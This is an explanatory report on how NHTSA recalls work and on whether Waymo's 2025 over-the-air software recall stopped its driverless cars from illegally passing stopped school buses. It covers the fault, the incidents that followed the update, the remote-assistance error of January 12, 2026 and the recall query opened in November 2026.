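# Checking whether over-the-air recalls of driverless cars work: the Waymo school bus recall and comparable cases

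## How a US vehicle recall works and how it is checked

On November 6, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety defects and recalls in the US, opened an inquiry into whether a software update had kept Waymo's driverless taxis from driving past stopped school buses. Waymo had recalled the software in December 2025 and reported that every affected car already had the fix, but most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after that.

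A recall in the United States is a legal procedure, and the vehicle does not have to be physically returned. When a manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify the agency and the owners and fix the defect free of charge. Congress created this system in 1966 through the law usually called the Vehicle Safety Act. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles under the act, so most of NHTSA's work on defects starts after the vehicles are on the road and something has gone wrong.

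### What counts as a defect

The legal definition of a defect is rather circular. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, which now contains the Act, a defect "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. The real test is in the definition of motor vehicle safety, which is performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when an accident happens.

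Because the Act covers defects in "performance," a driverless car that drives exactly as its code directs is still defective if that driving creates an unreasonable risk. This applies even if no one has been hurt, and Waymo recalled its software while reporting that the behavior had caused no collisions. The Act doesn't specify what rate of illegal passes makes the risk unreasonable, so it gives no threshold for deciding when a repaired fleet is acceptable again.

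The definition of equipment covers "any system, part, or component" of a vehicle as first made, along with later replacements and improvements. It doesn't mention software, but an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving, fits easily. Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), identifies the recalled equipment as the software of its fifth-generation ADS, from the August 20, 2025 release up to but not including the November 5 release. It gives the part number as "N/A". The recall number contains an E for equipment instead of the V used for vehicle recalls. In effect, Waymo recalled a range of software versions, which were running on 3,067 cars.

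### Who decides, and what the company must file

Usually the manufacturer decides whether to recall a vehicle. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 573* (2020), a manufacturer must report a defect once either it or the head of NHTSA determines that the defect is related to safety. A legally voluntary recall can still be made under pressure. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes the school bus recall as voluntary, and legally it was. But NHTSA had been investigating since October 2025, and on November 24 its official Tanya Topka emailed Waymo to ask whether it had put in an appropriate software fix (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's safety board chose to recall eight days later.

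A company that refuses to issue a recall can delay it for some time. In 2023 NHTSA tentatively found that airbag inflators from the supplier ARC were defective. The next steps were a public hearing and then possibly a court case to obtain a recall order, according to Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes take too long*.

A manufacturer must file a Part 573 report within five working days of a determination that a safety defect exists. The report must identify the recalled vehicles or equipment, explain how the company identified them, and explain how they differ from similar ones it left out. It must also give the total number recalled, estimate the percentage that actually have the defect, describe the defect and its risk, and provide a dated chronology of the events that led to the recall decision. Finally, it must describe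 the remedy program, including a plan for reimbursing owners who have already paid for a repair and the dates on which the company will send recall letters. The company can submit some of this information later if it does not yet have it.

A manufacturer must describe its remedy but need not attach evidence that it works. The rule requires test results only when a vehicle breaches a specific federal standard, and those results are used to establish the breach. The report's only account of how Waymo tested the school bus fix before release is the phrase "successful validation".

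NHTSA does not choose the repair either. Under *49 USC 30120*, the manufacturer chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price. The Act's definition of an "adequate repair" rules out only a repair that leaves the vehicle's operation substantially impaired. That standard works tolerably for a brake hose, but it gives the agency very little to measure against when a driving behavior has become rarer without disappearing.

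### When the manufacturer owns every car

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer then has 60 days to write to owners, and must send NHTSA a draft of the letter first. The notification rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) require the envelope to bear the phrase "SAFETY RECALL NOTICE" in capitals. Dealers receive repair instructions, then wait for owners to bring their cars in.

Waymo owns all the affected cars and updates their software over the air, meaning by wireless connection, so it told NHTSA that no notices and no further recall schedule were necessary. The form's entries for notification dates are "No Dealers" and "No Owners". Waymo installed the update between November 5 and November 17, 2025, before the recall formally began with the filing of its report on December 10.

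Part 573 applies to vehicles and equipment that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer". That description fits Waymo's software awkwardly, since Waymo owns the cars and can replace the software overnight, but the company filed under Part 573 anyway.

The absence of owners also removes a check, because owners notice when a repair has not held. In *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018), the Transportation Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, traced 18 of 24 concerns NHTSA had about remedies between 2012 and 2016 to consumer complaints. Robotaxi riders don't drive the car every day or take it back to a dealer, so reports of a failed fix have to come from outsiders, such as school districts, or from the company itself.

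### The stages of an investigation

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) runs the inquiries and does not open many. *Open for Business*, a survey by the law firm Sidley, counted 28 new ones between mid-March and the end of November 2025.

The first formal stage is a preliminary evaluation, in which ODI tries to establish whether there is a problem, how widespread it is and how dangerous it is. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), ODI opened the school bus evaluation on October 17, 2025 in response to media reports. ODI's main tool at this stage is a letter of questions that the company must answer. Its letter to Waymo, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), contains twelve numbered requests. ODI asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it, the software version the car was running, every relevant analysis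 Waymo had done or planned, every relevant design change since March 2020, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company that fails to answer fully risks a civil penalty, which can reach $27,874 a day for each violation and is capped at $139,356,994 when the violations are related.

A preliminary evaluation can end with ODI closing the file, the company recalling the product, or ODI moving to an engineering analysis, which is a deeper technical study. On November 13, 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of Honda and Acura models after 701 complaints about the feature that shuts the engine off at a stop. Drivers reported that the engine would not start again, and NHTSA sought to determine the "scope and severity" of the problem. If ODI concludes that there is a safety defect and the manufacturer still will not recall the product, NHTSA can issue a tentative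 finding and hold a hearing, as it did with ARC.

In a recall query, ODI checks whether the remedy in an existing recall works or whether the recall covered enough vehicles. The Waymo query was the sixth of 2026 by the agency's numbering, and the third in two weeks. One of the others also concerns software. Ford had recalled Maverick pickups whose rear-view camera image could freeze in reverse, dealers had updated the software, and five owners then complained that the image still froze. Ford had reported further failures itself, but NHTSA redacted the number.

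Such a query can lead to a much larger recall. DOT OIG describes a brake-light recall from January 2009 that covered 8,012 vehicles. ODI opened an investigation of that recall in February 2013, after 197 complaints, and in May 2014 the manufacturer issued a new recall covering 2.4 million vehicles. ODI can also close a query based on the manufacturer's own explanation, as it did in 2010 with Honda's first recalls of Takata airbags.

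An audit query examines a company's conduct, including how it ran a recall, whether it sent NHTSA the required documents on time, and whether its general recall procedures are sound. In July 2015, one led to a consent order against Fiat Chrysler with a $105 million civil penalty. The company admitted to violations that included failing to provide an adequate and timely remedy. More recently, NHTSA has used an audit query to examine Tesla's crash reporting. Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD crash data* describes the agency checking whether any old reports are still missing.

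If a remedy turns out to be inadequate, NHTSA has formal powers beyond asking for a new recall. It can demand records, inspect, and subpoena witnesses. It can order a second round of owner letters, or make a manufacturer speed up a repair program that is too slow. It can also hold a hearing on whether the manufacturer has met its duty to remedy the defect, and order it to act if it has not. Owner letters and faster repair programs are meant to reach cars that have not been repaired, so they are useless for a fleet in which every car received the update within twelve days. That leaves the agency with its powers to gather information, hold a hearing and order the manufacturer to act.

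### Completion rate and remedy effectiveness

The completion rate is the share of recalled vehicles that have received the remedy. NHTSA's formula, as DOT OIG gives it, leaves out vehicles that nobody can repair any more:

completion rate = remedied vehicles ÷ (recalled vehicles − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise disposed of) × 100

In an ordinary recall, the hard part is getting the remedy to every vehicle. NHTSA told Congress that 60 percent of the vehicles that the major light-vehicle manufacturers recalled between 2014 and 2018 had received the remedy by the fifth quarter of the recall. Most of the early Takata recalls had lower completion rates. Waymo's recalled vehicles all had the remedy on the day the company filed its recall.

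Remedy effectiveness is a different matter: whether the remedy stops the dangerous behavior, or reduces it enough. A recall can score perfectly on completion and fail here, and this happened with metal parts long before anyone recalled a driverless car. In April 2015 an owner told NHTSA that a rear axle had failed, and the vehicle had rolled over, after the recall repair for exactly that fault. The agency's test center then inspected 22 vehicles that had been through the repair and found compromised axles in six of them, or 27 percent. All 22 would have counted as complete. (ODI did not open an investigation, and did not record why.)

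An inspector can check an axle by looking at it, but confirming that a car has the new software doesn't show what it will do at the next stopped school bus. To judge that, one needs to know how many violations occurred and how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, both before and after the update. The line about encounters may therefore be the most useful one in ODI's letter to Waymo.

Manufacturers must routinely report only a recall's completion. They send NHTSA quarterly progress reports for 18 months after telling owners that a remedy is available. According to NHTSA, these reports give the number of vehicles remedied, the number inspected that needed no remedy, and the number exported, stolen, scrapped or belonging to owners whom the company could not reach. They do not count failures after the repair. Once all its cars had the remedy, a robotaxi fleet would report 100 percent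 completion every quarter, however the cars were driving. A standing NHTSA order requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes, but it does not cover illegal passes of school buses in which the car hits nothing.

### What the inspector general found

Congress ordered the 2018 audit in a 2015 transport law because it was concerned about how NHTSA had handled the Takata airbag recalls. The auditors randomly sampled 94 of the 1,384 recalls of light passenger vehicles between 2012 and 2016, and also reviewed ODI's internal records.

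DOT OIG found that NHTSA's staff generally did not question a manufacturer's choice of remedy unless they had some reason to think it inadequate. An engineer was supposed to review the repair instructions for higher-priority recalls, but kept only informal notes. Those notes recommended pursuing six recalls, and the auditors could confirm that ODI had acted on three of them. Staff logged 24 concerns about remedies and proposed investigating five, but managers turned down all five. ODI opened seven other investigations of remedies in those years, but did not record what had prompted them at the screening stage. In one case from 2017, ODI did not open an investigation even though it had 19 complaints that a brake-light repair had not worked and its own risk matrix supported investigating.

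The completion figures were no more reliable. Manufacturers collected numbers from dealers and typed them into NHTSA's website, a process that one company official admitted had produced errors. NHTSA did not verify the results, although it has the legal power to do so. Its procedures called for an audit when a recall's completion rate was still too low after 18 months. The auditors found 205 recalls below that threshold but no audits prompted by a low rate.

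The auditors compared NHTSA with the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which handles recalls of household goods. The commission's investigators visit companies and shops to verify information for roughly 60 percent of product recalls, and may close a recall with an inspection that looks at incidents since the remedy. This is a modest check on whether recalls work, and NHTSA had no routine equivalent.

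NHTSA accepted three of the six recommendations in full and three in part. It objected mainly to routinely verifying manufacturers' information. It did not agree that it should "divert resources" to this when it had no reason to doubt the information and companies already faced civil and criminal penalties for false statements. This position is defensible given hundreds of recalls a year, but it means the agency examines a remedy only after something has visibly gone wrong. All three recall queries of October and November 2026, for example, followed reports of failures after the repair.

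All six recommendations were "resolved but open" when the audit came out in July 2018, meaning NHTSA had agreed on a plan but not yet carried it out. It promised to finish by June 3, 2019. Even then, it might not apply the changes consistently. DOT OIG (2016) had already found that NHTSA completed the changes it agreed to after an earlier audit but did not apply them consistently.

DOT OIG (2023) audited ODI again, using a sample of investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021 to examine how the office identifies and investigates defects. It found that ODI did not consistently follow its own procedures for escalating an issue, and made twelve recommendations. NHTSA agreed with ten, agreed in part with one, and proposed an alternative to the last. DOT OIG classed all twelve as resolved but open at publication. One that is still open would give ODI a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers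 over possible defects. ODI was doing roughly that kind of negotiating with Waymo in November 2025.

The auditors have recently had other priorities. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 22 audit reports for the six months to March 2026, none on NHTSA. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, had made two recommendations to NHTSA on recalls that were still open in 2024. Both came from a review of how to get more recalled vehicles repaired.

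## The school bus defect and Waymo's software fix

Waymo traced the school bus fault to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses. The software treats public buses and school buses as priority vehicles, and moves the car on if it seems to be holding one up. This is appropriate when a city bus is trying to pull out from the curb, but not when children are getting on or off a school bus. Other vehicles must then stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the flashing red lights and folds in the stop arm, the hinged stop sign on the side of the bus.

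### How the fault worked

The feature was not new. According to the recall report that NHTSA published, it caused no trouble of this kind until the software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. From then on, an encounter with a school bus could go like this:

1. The car slows or stops for a school bus that has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
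2. While the car waits, the software predicts what the vehicles around it will do next.
3. From those predictions, it calculates that the car may be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It ranks clearing the way above waiting, and the car drives on before the bus has finished.

Waymo did not explain what was wrong with the new predictions. Presumably the software sometimes expected a bus to pull away when it was staying stopped. Engineers call such a fault a regression, meaning one that a later software change introduces or brings back. Regressions can be hard to catch in testing. The new prediction method may have looked fine by itself, and the older feature had been there for some time, but the two together caused the fault.

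Every recalled car ran the affected software, so Waymo reported that 100 percent of them had the defect. But the defect appeared only in certain circumstances, and the filing includes no figure for how often those occurred.

The fix changed the ranking in the last step so that the software no longer puts getting out of a vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. Waymo described no change to the prediction method, so the software may still wrongly calculate that the car is blocking a bus, but that error should no longer make the car move. The new ranking can help only if the software has detected the bus and its signals.

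Waymo also wrote that the release contained "other enhancements" to behavior around school buses, but did not list them. If illegal passes became rarer after the update, nobody outside the company could tell which change was responsible.

### The first known event and the Atlanta video

Waymo dated the first known event to September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, which led to NHTSA's preliminary evaluation of October 17. The public documents don't establish whether these were the same event.

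ODI described the Atlanta pass in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car, with nobody at the wheel, came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, passing the crossing control arm (a bar that swings out from the front bumper) near students who were getting off. It drove away down the bus's left side, past the stop arm.

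Waymo's entry for September 22 does not mention a city, a maneuver around the bus, or a video. According to the entry, the car slowed but did not stop, and Waymo learned of the event from its own field monitoring. Waymo's public explanation of the Atlanta pass, in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, was different again. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. That account fits poorly with the fault described in the recall, because a car that could not detect the signals would not have been waiting for them.

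There is one more small piece of evidence against a match. Atlanta's school district had reported six illegal passes by early December, and police had mailed Waymo six notices of violation with $1,000 fines, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the filmed pass was one of the six, it drew a fine, whereas Waymo wrote that its first known event did not result in a citation. (Waymo may not count a mailed notice as a citation.)

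There may still have been only one event, since a car can slow to 5 mph before it stops. If so, Waymo's entry leaves out most of what made the incident alarming. If there were two events, the company's chronology of the recall omits the one that started the federal investigation. The chronology also omits the investigation itself.

The filing is also vague about when Waymo realized it had a problem. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analyzing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses with the stop arm out, and the company only later identified the September 22 event as the first. Philip Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo reacted only once there was public pressure. The chronology doesn't refute this, because Waymo did not say when its monitoring first picked up the event or when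 the October analysis began.

### From one incident to nineteen

ODI had one incident on file when it opened its evaluation. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, ODI thought earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely.

The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review existing footage from its stop-arm cameras. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, recalled in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had not reported any passes by Waymo cars. By October 29 the district had found 12, and its lawyers wrote to Waymo that day asking for $2,100 in unpaid fines and immediate action.

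On October 30, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the software change as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. The letter probably did not cause this decision, since the engineers had already developed the change, but it means Waymo knew of the Austin violations when it chose how fast to release it. The committee also began analyzing how much risk the behavior posed.

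This may not have been Waymo's first attempt at a fix. *NHTSA Investigating Waymo Self-Driving Cabs After School Bus Incident*, an article in The Truth About Cars on the opening of the federal investigation, reports that Waymo said it had already updated its software to avoid similar incidents and had more changes coming. The recall chronology lists no update before November 5. Either Waymo did not consider the earlier change part of the remedy, or it said it had updated the software before it had done so.

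### The rollout and the Austin letter

Waymo began installing the hotfix on November 5 and wrote to the Austin district the same day that it had made "certain software updates" to improve how its cars behaved around school buses. If it meant the hotfix, the assurance was premature, because Waymo released the update in stages and did not finish until November 17. A staged release limits the damage if the update itself is faulty, but this one also left part of the fleet driving for up to twelve more days on software that Waymo knew was faulty.

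The Austin Independent School District replied on November 20 with a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). According to the letter, Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week, and five of those passes came after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district's lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required." They demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

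The dates support the complaint about speed better than the complaint that the updates did not work. NewsNation reported that the latest of the 19 passes, on South First Street, happened on November 14. All five therefore happened during the rollout, at least three days before Waymo finished it, so they cannot show that a fully updated fleet was still failing.

It is not public whether any of those five cars already had the update. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the recalled fault, the latest dated November 14, the day the last of the five cars made the South First Street pass. If that citation was for that pass, Waymo's account implies that the car was still running the old software, because the company described the fault as happening before a car received the remedy. If the car did have the update, the remedy failed. The software versions that ODI later requested would show which of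 the five cars had the update.

The district also could not have known by November 20 whether the completed update was working. Only three days had passed since the rollout ended, and the district was learning of violations late. It had learned of three more since November 18, but the newest was already several days old. The first evidence against the completed update came on December 1, when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. The bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

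### Waymo's refusal to stop at school hours

The district's letter reached NHTSA quickly. Topka, who directs ODI, emailed Waymo on November 24 to ask whether it had stopped driving during the hours the district had requested, or planned to. She also asked whether Waymo would file a recall if it had made a fix. The second question matters legally because a company that files a recall admits to a safety defect, which it does not do by quietly updating its software.

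Waymo kept its cars on the road, at first saying that the updates had meaningfully improved performance. On December 4, district officials showed the company the December 1 video and again asked it to stop. According to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), the district's spokesperson said Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations." A Waymo spokesperson told the same outlet that performance was now "better than human drivers in this important area."

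The two sides applied different standards. The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law, which no software developer could honestly give. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, who often pass school buses illegally. The Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August. Beating that record is a fairly modest achievement, and Waymo gave no rates for either its cars or human drivers. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo product director, told ABC News that people should not "expect perfection," though Good Morning America also quoted Nihalani as conceding that operating safely "isn't enough." Koopman proposes a standard between the two, under which a robotaxi should be at least as safe in each specific situation as a careful and competent human driver. A careful driver does not pass a school bus with its stop arm out, so by that standard a better-than-average record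 would not justify continuing to operate.

A pause would have been expensive, because the hours the district named total more than eight every school day and cover both rush hours. Koopman suggests narrower options, such as keeping cars away from scheduled bus stops around their scheduled times, which school districts publish. Either a pause or a narrower restriction would have served as an interim remedy, a temporary precaution until the final repair is ready. It would have done the most good between October 30 and November 17, when Waymo knew the cause but had not yet updated every car. The district made its demand after that period. Waymo's refusal was defensible on the evidence available that week, but much less so after December 1.

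Waymo's Safety Board met on December 2, reviewed information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to issue a recall. The company announced the decision late on Friday, December 5. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo believed the fixes it had already made were sufficient and that it would not suspend service. Waymo filed the recall on December 10.

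The December recall brought no new software. The filing describes one repair, the November update, which Waymo had finished installing more than three weeks earlier. Critics often count the update and the recall as two repairs. Koopman writes of two failed attempts at a fix, and the district drew the same distinction in a statement that appears in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A violation in mid-December is therefore further evidence about the November update, not evidence that a second update failed.

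### The recalled fault and the other illegal passes

Waymo recalled its software for one cause of illegal passes, but the counts suggest there were others. The Austin school district, which mails a citation for each pass, had recorded 19 by November 14. The Atlanta district had reported six by November 11. Waymo attributed only 12 citations, dated September 25 to November 14, to the recalled fault. That leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 unattributed, or 13 of the 25 across both cities if Atlanta's notices count as citations. Waymo may have been slow to receive or classify some of them, but it did not tell NHTSA that any were still under review.

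Some of the leftover passes seem too early to have been caused by this fault. The Austin videos cover a period starting on August 19, the first day of school, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The faulty release is dated August 20, and most cars did not have it until about four weeks later. The station did not date each video, so it is unknown how many are that early, and there may not have been a violation on August 19 itself. However, both of the station's reports describe the violations as running from the start of term.

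Atlanta's count is stronger evidence because it starts in May 2025, before the August release existed. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives the same starting month for a later total of nine. Either something else made a car pass a school bus that spring, or Waymo was wrong that the fault first appeared with the August release and the recall covers too few software versions. Waymo's reference to "increased rates" in October also suggests that there were earlier passes, but the company did not tell NHTSA how frequent they were or what had caused them.

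The videos also only partly match the recalled fault, which starts with a car that has stopped or is slowing down. In Atlanta, cars slowed or paused and then carried on, and at least three times a car crossed a double yellow line to get around the bus. Some of the Austin cars stopped briefly and drove around the bus seconds later. Others did not stop at all, or passed the first of the bus's two stop arms and then halted abruptly beside the bus. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, also said some cars did not stop before they reached the bus.

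Koopman concludes that Waymo's explanation "simply does not match up with the videos." The best evidence for this is that some cars never visibly slowed, which cannot be explained by a fault that makes a waiting car move off. A second objection, that the cars were generally not moving to unblock the bus, is weaker because Waymo says the software wrongly calculated that the car was in the way. One would therefore expect to see cars moving off for no visible reason.

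NHTSA defined the problem more broadly than Waymo did. Its information request of December 3, the day after the Safety Board's decision, covered passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload, doing so, or finishing, and passing one at any time while its stop arm is out, whether or not the car had first slowed down. The agency asked how Waymo's software detects and classifies stopped school buses, whether its approach varies from place to place, and what part remote assistance plays, meaning advice from a human at a distance when a car asks for help. An error in any of these could cause an illegal pass that the November fix would not prevent. Remote assistance led to one on January 12, 2026, when a remote worker wrongly told a waiting car that the bus ahead did not have active signals, the National Transportation Safety Board found in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed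 School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A fix could therefore completely correct the recalled fault while cars kept passing school buses for other reasons. A bus camera records that a car passed but not why. The evidence of why is in Waymo's logs, and Waymo itself sorted the incidents to reach the figure of 12. In its letter, NHTSA did ask for material that would let it check that sorting. Besides the video, it requested a synchronized rendering of each incident, showing the path the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. An investigator could use these to see whether the software had expected the bus to move.

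## Violations after the fix and the November 2026 recall query

By November 17, 2025, every recalled Waymo car had the new software. An illegal pass of a school bus after that date is a post-remedy incident, meaning that the car had already been repaired. NHTSA classifies most of the incidents it has counted as post-remedy. Only a few of these are public, and nearly all of those come from Austin, where, according to School Transportation News, the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024.

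### The known incidents

| Date | Place | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2025 | Austin | A Waymo passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute |
| January 12, 2026 | Austin, East Oltorf Street | A Waymo stopped for a bus, then drove past it after a remote worker gave a wrong answer |
| January 14, 2026 | Austin | A Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route |
| By mid-January 2026 | Austin | Two or three more passes, dates not public |
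| Between November 2025 and January 2026 | Atlanta | Up to three passes, dates not public |

The Austin district had recorded 19 violations by November 14 and 24 by mid-January. The second total comes from a January 14 statement and may not include that day's incident. Some of the undated passes could be older ones the district found late, as happened in November. But Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed an early December session where Waymo tested its cars around the district's buses. If the December 1 pass came before that session, three or four of the five new violations happened after Waymo finished the update.

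The district's police chief told Fox Business that the December 1 pass proved the programming changes had not solved the problem. This was right in the sense that mattered to the district, since an updated car had still passed a loading bus, but it doesn't show that the recalled fault had survived. The chief described how long the bus's lights had been flashing but not how long the Waymo had been there. If the car waited for most of that time and then moved off, its behavior would resemble the recalled fault. If it arrived at the end and drove straight past, the software probably failed to recognize the bus or its signals.

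In Atlanta, the school district's count rose from six on November 11 to nine by January, so some or all of the last three may have happened after the fix. There is little information from anywhere else. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations by automated cars around its buses, and other districts did not reply. A district without stop-arm cameras, or one that had never searched its footage for Waymo cars, could have had violations without knowing, as Austin did until it looked.

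No incident after January 14 has a public date. But Waymo has said it has received no citations since March 2026, which suggests it received one in March or shortly before. The violations therefore probably continued for at least some weeks after the last one on the list.

### What happened on January 12

The January 12 case is by far the best documented, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated it. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate vehicles. It announced an inquiry into Waymo and Austin's school buses in January 2026, when the district had counted about two dozen violations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

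The NTSB published a preliminary account on March 3. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus going west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. A Waymo with nobody in it was coming the other way, in the left eastbound lane, and it was the first vehicle to stop. (International Business Times later placed it behind the bus, but the NTSB worked from video.)

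Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind followed it. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, one of them a Waymo, and none crashed.

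The NTSB has not explained why the worker gave the wrong answer. Its account does not cover what the worker could see, how long the worker had to decide, or how Waymo trains people to answer this question. The three westbound cars crossed between the Waymo and the bus and may have briefly blocked the view, though the NTSB doesn't suggest that they did. The investigation was still open in September 2026, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

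### How the fix could work and the car still pass

The November update ranks staying still for a school bus first, but that ranking can take effect only after the software has established that the vehicle ahead is a school bus and that its lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. On January 12 the software could not confirm at least one of these conditions and sent the question to a person. The person answered no, so the new ranking did not apply and the software had no basis for keeping the vehicle stopped.

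The new ranking could work every time in thousands of simulated encounters if the simulated software always correctly identified a bus with active signals. The simplest reading of the NTSB's account is that the January failure happened before the car applied the ranking. However, the agency has not published the car's logs, and only those could rule out some contribution from the old fault.

The incident involved a design flaw as well as human error, because the car had already stopped and one wrong answer from one person was enough to send it past two extended stop arms. Waymo could require a second person to confirm such an answer, or have the car stay stopped whenever its sensors detect a stop arm, whatever the remote worker says. It's not public whether Waymo has done either, or when it introduced the question. The November release contained unspecified "other enhancements" for school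 buses, and if the question was one of them, the update created a new way for the car to go wrong.

Whether the January 12 incident counts against the recall depends on the definition of the defect. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on too soon, as the car on East Oltorf Street did. If that behavior is the defect, the remedy did not fix it. But Waymo also gave a cause, which was that the software moved the cars to stop blocking other vehicles, and the January incident seems to have had a different one. If the defect is limited to the cause Waymo gave, the remedy may have worked, and Waymo has a second problem that might need its own recall.

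Defining the problem by the behavior seems better for a safety regulator, since a child stepping off the bus faces the same danger either way. It is also closer to NHTSA's approach. In its December 2025 letter to Waymo, the agency defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to the driving. This would cover a remote worker's screen in Michigan, whereas Waymo's recall covered only the software in the cars.

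### The recall query

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on November 6, 2026, and closed the preliminary evaluation it had begun in October 2025. According to Claims Journal, the query is meant to assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the post-remedy incidents. Those causes could settle whether the remedy was adequate, because if the old fault kept recurring, the update did not fix what it was meant to fix. If the causes were new, NHTSA will have to decide whether a remedy for illegal passes should have dealt with them too.

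The blog Bot Mutiny summarized the agency's opening document in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses that had their lights flashing or a stop arm out, and that "a majority" of them happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA did not publish the number.

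These opening documents include a small table that sorts incidents by the source of the report. The October 2025 table was complete and showed one incident, from a media report. In the new table, NHTSA listed eight traffic citations from the Austin district under "other" and marked both the manufacturer's figure and the total as confidential. It presumably hid the total because anyone could otherwise subtract the visible entries from it to get Waymo's figure.

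The word "majority" still allows a rough estimate. Austin had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta six before Waymo finished the update. If NHTSA counted all 25, a majority after November 17 means at least 26 later incidents and 51 in total. If it counted only Austin's 19, the minimums are 20 later incidents and 39 in total. The school districts' public figures account for at most eight incidents after the update, five in Austin and three in Atlanta, and those figures stop in January.

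So either NHTSA has left many of the early violations out of its count, or most of the post-remedy incidents have never been made public and probably came from Waymo's own records. The second seems more likely, because Waymo's monitoring can detect passes that no bus camera records and that never lead to a citation, as it did with the first event in the recall chronology. The eight Austin citations don't show which explanation is right, because the district had reported three times as many violations by January, and NHTSA may have counted the others under Waymo's reports to avoid counting them twice.

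The query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the 3,067 in the recall. The difference is unexplained, but the most likely reason is that Waymo had retired some of the recalled cars. The query covers only part of the current fleet, because a June 2026 recall of the same generation of driving system, over closed freeway construction zones, covered 3,871 cars. This is consistent with Mathieu St-Pierre's report on the car site Ecolo Auto, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026), that the query covers nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns.

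On those figures, the query leaves out almost a thousand cars with the same driving system, presumably ones that entered service after the recall. This is odd because Waymo sends the latest release to all its driverless cars, so a newer car could pass a school bus for the same reason as an older one. Leaving out later cars would make sense if the recall were for a faulty part, since they might have a different part. NHTSA can still ask about the newer cars, and an accurate estimate of how well the software now performs would have to include them.

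NHTSA has said that most of the incidents it counted came after the update. That is a reason to open a query, but the agency has not yet determined why the incidents happened or whether the fix was inadequate.

### What NHTSA asked Waymo for

NHTSA's letter to Waymo of December 3, 2025, sent during the preliminary evaluation, is the best guide to how the agency might answer its two questions. Waymo had until January 20, 2026 to reply. Even if it obtained an extension, it had to send whatever it had by that date.

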